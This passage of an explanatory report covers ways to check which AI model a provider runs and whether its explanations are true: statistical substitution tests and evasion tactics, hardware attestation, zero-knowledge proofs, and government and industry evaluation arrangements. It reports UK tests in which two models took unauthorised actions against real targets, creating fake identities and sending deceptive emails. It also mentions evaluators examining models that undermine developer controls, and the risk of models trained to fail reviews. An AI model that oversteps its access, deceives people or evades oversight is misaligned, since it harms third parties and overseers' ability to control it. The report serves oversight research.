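Suppose the averages are 1.8, 2.0 and 1.5, so D is 0.8. To test whether chance could explain this, the customer shuffles the replies between the two samples 1,000 times and recalculates D each time. If only 12 shuffles give 0.8 or more, the two sources probably differ.

Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and makes a model cheaper to run. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically detected an alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test found that eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, while chance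 alone would have produced one or two. Some services were further from the real model than a different model would have been.

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because a provider may have made a mistake in its settings or used different software to run the model. And a provider that does want to cheat can often avoid detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined the main methods from the cheat's point of view:

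- Software that recognises a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. For a model and its quantized version, it did no better than guessing.
- Asking the model its name is useless if the provider has instructed it to give another one. Models also rarely know their own size.
- Benchmark scores barely change. A quantized version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original.
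- Gao's test loses its power if the provider mixes models. When a quantized version answered 20% of the requests, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would have by chance.
- A provider can recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the real model.

The best software method compares the probabilities the model assigned to each token, because these are very sensitive to changes in the weights. But many services don't reveal them, and the probabilities vary a little between machines running the same model.

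Newer work applies the tests to resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that what one reseller sold as GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official service on two benchmarks. The paper cautions that passing would not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the questions asked. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 16 models to evaluate a test that also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model.

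All these comparisons need a trusted reference. Only the developer of a proprietary model has its weights, but an auditor can save a few hundred replies on the last day of an audit and compare them with the service's replies a month later. This would show whether the service as a whole had changed noticeably, but not which version refused a particular applicant on a particular day.

### Attestation by secure hardware

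Some processors can produce evidence about a single decision. They run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the machine whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The process has four steps:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads into the sealed area.
2. That software loads the model and calculates the fingerprint of its weights.
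3. The chip signs a statement containing both fingerprints, using a secret key that the owner can't extract.
4. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with those of the version an auditor examined.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a signed statement, called an attestation, to connect an audit to later use of the model. The developer sends its model into the sealed area encrypted, and the auditor does the same with its test questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The software runs the tests, and the chip signs the attestation, which links the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions to the result. The attestation then goes into a public register.

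When the model goes into service, it runs in another sealed area. The software there compares the model's fingerprint with the register and stops if they don't match. With every reply, the customer gets an attestation that links the model, the question, the reply and the audit result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a driverless car could use this method after an accident to prove in court that the audited model was driving at the time. The method would also catch honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version.

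They built a prototype with a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's secure hardware.

| | Ordinary processor, sealed area | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the sealed area of an ordinary processor was 2.2 times as expensive as running it outside that area, and about 48 times as expensive as running it on a graphics processor. Most of the 48-fold difference comes from the ordinary processor being slower, and newer graphics processors have their own secure modes. When Cai and colleagues ran a model of similar size on an Nvidia H100 chip, the secure mode reduced its output by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

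The accuracy in the table is lower largely because the model had to be quantized to fit into memory. The scheme from Schnabl's group lets a developer attest that a small version derives from a larger one, audit the small one and deploy the large one. This is a weakness, because two versions whose accuracy differs by 7.5 percentage points may also differ in the behaviour an auditor cares about. Auditing the version that customers will use would be safer.

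Attestation requires trusting the maker of the chip instead of the AI company. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can sign false statements. The workshop summary notes that current hardware offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious weakness when the party being checked owns the building where the chips are. It adds that today's secure modes are mostly unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts, but the audit's secrets are then exposed if any one of those chips is compromised.

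An attestation also covers only what is inside the sealed area. If a bank enters the wrong number of house moves, the attestation will record a decision based on the wrong number. If the bank keeps its instructions to the model, or the program that turns a score into a refusal, outside the sealed area, it can change them without affecting the attestation. To attest its explanations, the bank must run the explanation software in the sealed area too.

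### Proving a computation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof provides similar evidence without relying on a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that binds it to one model without revealing the weights. With each decision, it sends a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. The customer's software checks the proof, which reveals nothing else about the model.

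The method makes errors easy to find. The company writes the whole calculation as a huge set of equations and encodes the numbers so that one false step would spoil a large share of the encoded values. The checker then examines a few of these values at random. If an error spoils half the values, the chance of missing it after checking 100 is (1/2)^100, or less than one in 10^30.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. It uses LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's results on altered copies of a person's record. A bank could cheat by choosing altered copies that make an embarrassing factor look harmless. To prevent this, the bank commits to a secret random number, the customer supplies another, and the two together determine the copies. The proof covers the model's output for each of 300 copies and shows that the weighted sum is within a small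 margin of the best possible fit. Checking this takes much less computation than repeating the search for the best fit.

The group tested ExpProof on three standard datasets, including the German loan data. Producing a proof took up to 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest record with the opposite result took almost five minutes. The neural networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units each and roughly 600 weights.

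If the proof passes, the customer knows that the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and that it followed the LIME procedure with the committed settings. The bank can't invent the explanation or switch to more convenient settings for a customer who might sue. However, unless a regulator chooses the settings, the bank can still pick convenient ones before it commits.

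A proof that the bank calculated an explanation as specified does not establish that the explanation is faithful, because LIME only approximates the model and the approximation may be poor. Yadav and colleagues also point out that a company can train a model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations, which ExpProof would certify as correctly calculated. To rule this out, the company would also have to prove how it trained the model.

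Proofs for language models have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Sable, described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), appeared the same month.

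| System | Model | Speed of proving | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion active per token) | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | About 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 135 MB | 19 seconds | No |

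Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single graphics processor. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, and the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. At these prices, a bank could prove every loan decision, but a chatbot company could probably afford to prove only a sample of its replies.

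By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token, but with a looser test that doesn't require each one to be the model's first choice. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices and the point where the model stopped. But Sable's proofs leak a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

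Both systems' proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Ordinary models round their calculations in ways that vary between machines, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5, Sable's version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. A provider that gives customers such proofs has to serve them the whole-number version, and an auditor has to examine that version.

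In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, aims to avoid the substitution by proving replies from models as companies already run them. So far the full proof is practical only for small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster but less certain method. The provider commits to all the intermediate results, which takes about six milliseconds, and then reveals those along a single path through the network. The customer can check them in 12 milliseconds, but an error elsewhere in the network could go unnoticed.

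Software can have faults even when the mathematics behind it is sound. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to check that the protocol is secure, and they wrote one of the two checking programs in Lean. Pogorelec reports that the developers still don't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code agree in every detail.

These systems could prove where a written explanation came from. If a loan agent writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, a proof covering the whole reply shows that the committed model produced those words. It doesn't show that her debts were the reason, since models often omit what influenced them. Proving a LIME explanation of the same agent would take longer, about 47 minutes for FlashProve at its reported speed with 300 altered files of 1,024 tokens each.

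Counterfactual explanations take less computation to prove and are easier to trust. If a phone company tells a customer that it would have accepted her if she had moved house once instead of twice, it needs to prove only two runs of the model, one with each number of moves. The two runs show that the statement is true of the committed model, so in this case the proof establishes that the explanation is faithful, although the company still chooses which true statement to give her.

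## How governments and technology firms check systems together

A bank can attach a cryptographic proof to every loan decision, but this achieves little unless somebody outside the bank asks for the proofs and can act on them. Governments and AI companies already examine systems together under several arrangements. Most of these focus on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and few include checks on whether a system's explanations are true.

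| Arrangement | What the firm hands over | Who tests | What becomes public | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Models, including unreleased ones | A centre in the Commerce Department | Some results | The firm decides |
| US review under the June 2026 order | A nearly finished model, for up to 30 days | Officials from several agencies | The order, but not the detailed rules | Nothing under the order itself, though the government has restricted releases in other ways |
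| UK AI Security Institute | Models, including unreleased ones | The institute's staff | Selected results | The firm decides |
| EU AI Office | Documents and, on demand, access to the model | The office or experts it appoints | Whatever the Commission decides to publish | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Nothing, unless the firm shares its report | The firm or a tester it hires | Whatever the firm chooses | The firm decides |
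| White House accord of September 2026 | Whatever the firm and its auditor agree | An auditor the firm hires | Nothing in particular | The firm's board is to make sure that problems get fixed |

### American tests before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop them from releasing a model that does badly in testing.

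A presidential order of 2 June 2026 added a second route for joint checks, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The model then goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer selects with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it sets no penalty for not taking part. But Levi and colleagues warn that companies that decline may find it harder to win government contracts.

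In early August the government and the leading companies agreed on a detailed framework, which the government does not plan to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieces together the framework's contents from press reports and people familiar with it. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. It seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry the government most. During the review, the government would log all access to the model and limit its use even by the developer's own employees. This would help with the risk of companies running unreleased models internally, as OpenAI did before the Medicare breach.

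Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter AI rules, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, criticised the arrangement as "de facto licensing". There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them to avoid the review. But that doesn't justify hiding who gets early access or what a company has to do to pass.

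Events in the weeks after the order are the strongest evidence that the review is less voluntary than it sounds. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes them. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group because the government had asked it to drop a planned general launch. The government cleared the wider launch in July.

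The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no law sets the conditions for such action and no court reviews the decision. In Bovens's terms, the government imposed consequences without publishing the standard it applied.

### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

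The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers, and has done so for longer. During its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety filters. It published the result and is building network controls and live monitoring.

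The institute ran these tests itself, so it did not have to rely on a company's account of what happened. Its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets. An explanation therefore requires access and records, which Australia lacked in the Medicare case, but they may not be enough.

The EU's AI Office has more legal power than the American and British testers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine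 it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require the office to examine a general-purpose model before its release, so the effect of these powers will depend on how often the office uses them.

In 2022 Singapore introduced AI Verify, a testing kit that companies run on their own systems. It combines software tests with a checklist of documents and processes, organised around eleven principles, including explainability. For conventional prediction models, the software can calculate Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs. The report helps a company show customers that it can produce explanations. But AI Verify has no pass mark, and calculating these values does not test whether they accurately reflect how the model reached its result. In 2025 the organisers ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist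 testing firms, which moves the scheme closer to an outside check.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four commitments:

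1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

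The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to meet to review compliance.

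Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. If the board committee meets a month later, it will probably have the auditor's plan to discuss but few findings.

The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors or criteria for audits. A company could keep the commitment by hiring a firm to read its safety policies for two weeks, or by giving a team of specialists access to its unreleased models for six months. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to show the report to the government or the public. There are no penalties either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

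Supporters see that as a strength. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "self-policing", and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies earn trust through safety. Speed is a better argument for the accord, since six competing companies promised outside audits in one afternoon, while the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed but called it only "a start", and the text allows for later legislation.

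The most detailed criticism of the accord comes from Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that favours accredited auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, she argues that the accord needs minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, rules on conflicts of interest and an independent review of audit quality. The gap she describes is still real, because the accord as it stands would let a firm help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, which California's new law forbids.

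Deciding who qualifies will be contentious. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on the risks of AI. Accounting and security firms have fewer such ties but less experience of testing frontier models. In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the body that polices American stockbrokers. The new body could settle who qualifies, but the companies being tested would have helped to write the tests.

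### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, which goes further than the accord, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the company's pledge of "ongoing, employee-like access". Under the pledge, the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks.

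Gyges rejects the comparison. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, but Anthropic could end the access of METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as an example. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. A law could give evaluators a right to keep their access, but it could not as easily supply experts who have no friends in the industry.

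OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise, and the company's first attempt shows what such access can mean in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
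- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

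In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks OpenAI's programme falls well short of employee-level access. He also says Goodfire's part resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

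If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules will probably make employees hesitate to report that managers ignored a warning. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

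The terms do contain one useful protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how the removals and other restrictions limit its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers of the Hugging Face inquiry had less information with which to judge its findings.

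AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for independent evaluators, several organisations with different expertise, transparency about methods and terms, protection against retaliation, and the same access as senior employees doing similar work. Judged by these conditions, OpenAI's programme does well on the number of organisations and reasonably well on transparency, but fails on access. The signatories include the heads of several groups that evaluate AI systems, so here too the critics would benefit from stronger rules.

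### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals would give government testing a legal basis, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, a developer could release its model unless the regulator intervened. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, an advanced model would need approval before release. If the regulator had enough staff to examine four models a year and companies finished ten, the FRONTIER Act would probably let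 six out untested, while the MONITOR Act would hold six back, including harmless ones. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the models are, which the tests are meant to determine.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and would allow limits on how fast the models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. The draft is closest to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes evaluators inside companies, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to stop risky training. Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the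 rules to its advantage.

Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. Nolan quotes Trahan, who criticizes the NSA's role in the unpublished framework and argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A company might also prefer a published rule to a phone call from the White House two weeks before a launch.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an existing California law as a critical first step. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues concede that California still has to strengthen the government checks.

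### Which arrangements examine explanations

None of the American, British or EU arrangements in the table at the start specifically requires a tester to check the explanations a system gives the people it affects. AI Verify covers explainability but leaves companies to do the checking themselves. Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closest among the frontier programmes, because one of its four questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers. The answer will help people who monitor agents, but it won't help an applicant rejected by a bank find out whether the reasons they were given are true.

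Other regulators do look at explanations. In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. It describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, which data went into it, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and the effects on people. The office can also audit organisations, and in November 2024 it reported on audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools, listing almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. The auditors compared what companies told candidates with what the tools did with their data. This can expose a false general description, but it does not check an individual rejection by rerunning it.

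The European Commission has stronger powers over large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must state the main factors that determine which posts they recommend. The Commission can inspect their premises, demand access to their algorithms and data, and require them to explain how the algorithms work. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system, preserve records of later changes until the end of the year, and give access to some of its technical interfaces.

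An inspector with all three could compare X's public explanation with its documents, and then with how the running system behaves. But the Commission wanted the material to investigate risks to society, and the explanations at issue describe how the system works in general. American bank examiners have gone further into individual cases, faulting how some lenders chose the reasons they gave for refusing credit, but they do not routinely rerun a random sample of refusals.

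### A procedure for checking explanations in use

The scheme below is hypothetical, but a data protection authority or an auditor hired under the White House accord could assemble it from methods used in audits, computer security and research on explanations. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that refuses 50,000 loan applications a year, and a regulator wants to know how many of the explanations for those refusals are false.

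The bank and the regulator first agree on what each explanation must contain, in terms that someone can test. "With €4,000 less debt, you would have been approved" is acceptable because a single run of the model can prove it wrong, while "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" is too vague to test. They also fix the explanation method and its settings in advance. Banks have good reasons to prefer vague wording, which makes agreement harder. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, there is also no accepted format that is both short enough to read and precise enough to test.

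**Draw logged decisions at random.** The bank deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with the regulator. Only when the year is over does the regulator draw the cases, so the bank can't know in advance which explanations need to be good. If a share p of the explanations is false, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). With p = 0.02 this gives 148.3, so the regulator needs 149 cases.

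| Share of explanations that are false | Cases needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size hardly depends on whether the bank refuses 50,000 people or five million, so the method is practical for large systems. But 149 cases are too few to check the explanations given to a minority group. If a tenth of the applicants are recent immigrants, the sample will include about 15 of them, and even if all 15 explanations are true, the regulator can rule out only an error rate above about 18% for that group. The regulator would have to draw 149 cases from each group it wants to check.

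Missing log entries are a harder problem, because a random sample of the log can't include a decision that the bank never recorded. The regulator can look for gaps by collecting refusal letters directly from applicants and checking that each refusal appears in the log. If 5% of refusals are missing, checking 59 randomly chosen letters gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing refusal.

The bank runs each case again with the original input and settings, and supplies an attestation of which model ran. If the original decision also came with an attestation, the regulator can confirm that the two models match. Rounding differs between machines, so the regulator needs several runs and an agreed tolerance. For an agent, the rerun is only as reliable as the stored replies from outside systems. Some cases will be impossible to reproduce. The regulator should count these separately and publish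 the number, because otherwise the bank could hide any awkward case by losing its file.

To test whether counterfactuals and lists of reasons are faithful to how the model decided, the regulator changes the facts they cite, and some they leave out, and runs the model again. No test for written reasoning is accepted by everyone, and the available ones miss some false explanations. If a test catches only 70% of false explanations, a true rate of 2% looks like 1.4%, and the regulator needs 213 cases instead of 149 for the same chance of finding one. The altered applications should look like ordinary ones so that the system doesn't detect the test.

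Suppose 3 of the 149 explanations are false. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%, or between about 200 and 3,000 people a year. A report should give that range, along with the model version, the test used and the cases that couldn't be rerun. The bank may object that details would reveal its model. A court or authority can weigh that claim for a particular document, but the number of false explanations is unlikely to be a trade secret. Under a voluntary arrangement, the bank could still refuse to publish it.

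**The bank corrects the fault.** It should give the three people in the sample true explanations, and reconsider their applications if the real reason was unlawful or rested on wrong data. The same fault has probably affected others, so the bank also has to search the remaining 49,851 refusals. The regulator then samples new decisions, because rechecking the old cases would show only that the bank had fixed those. This step needs legal force more than the others. A data protection authority can order a bank to correct its practices, but an auditor under the White House accord can only report to the board committee. Some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate before the fault is corrected, and a corrected letter won't refund the extra interest.
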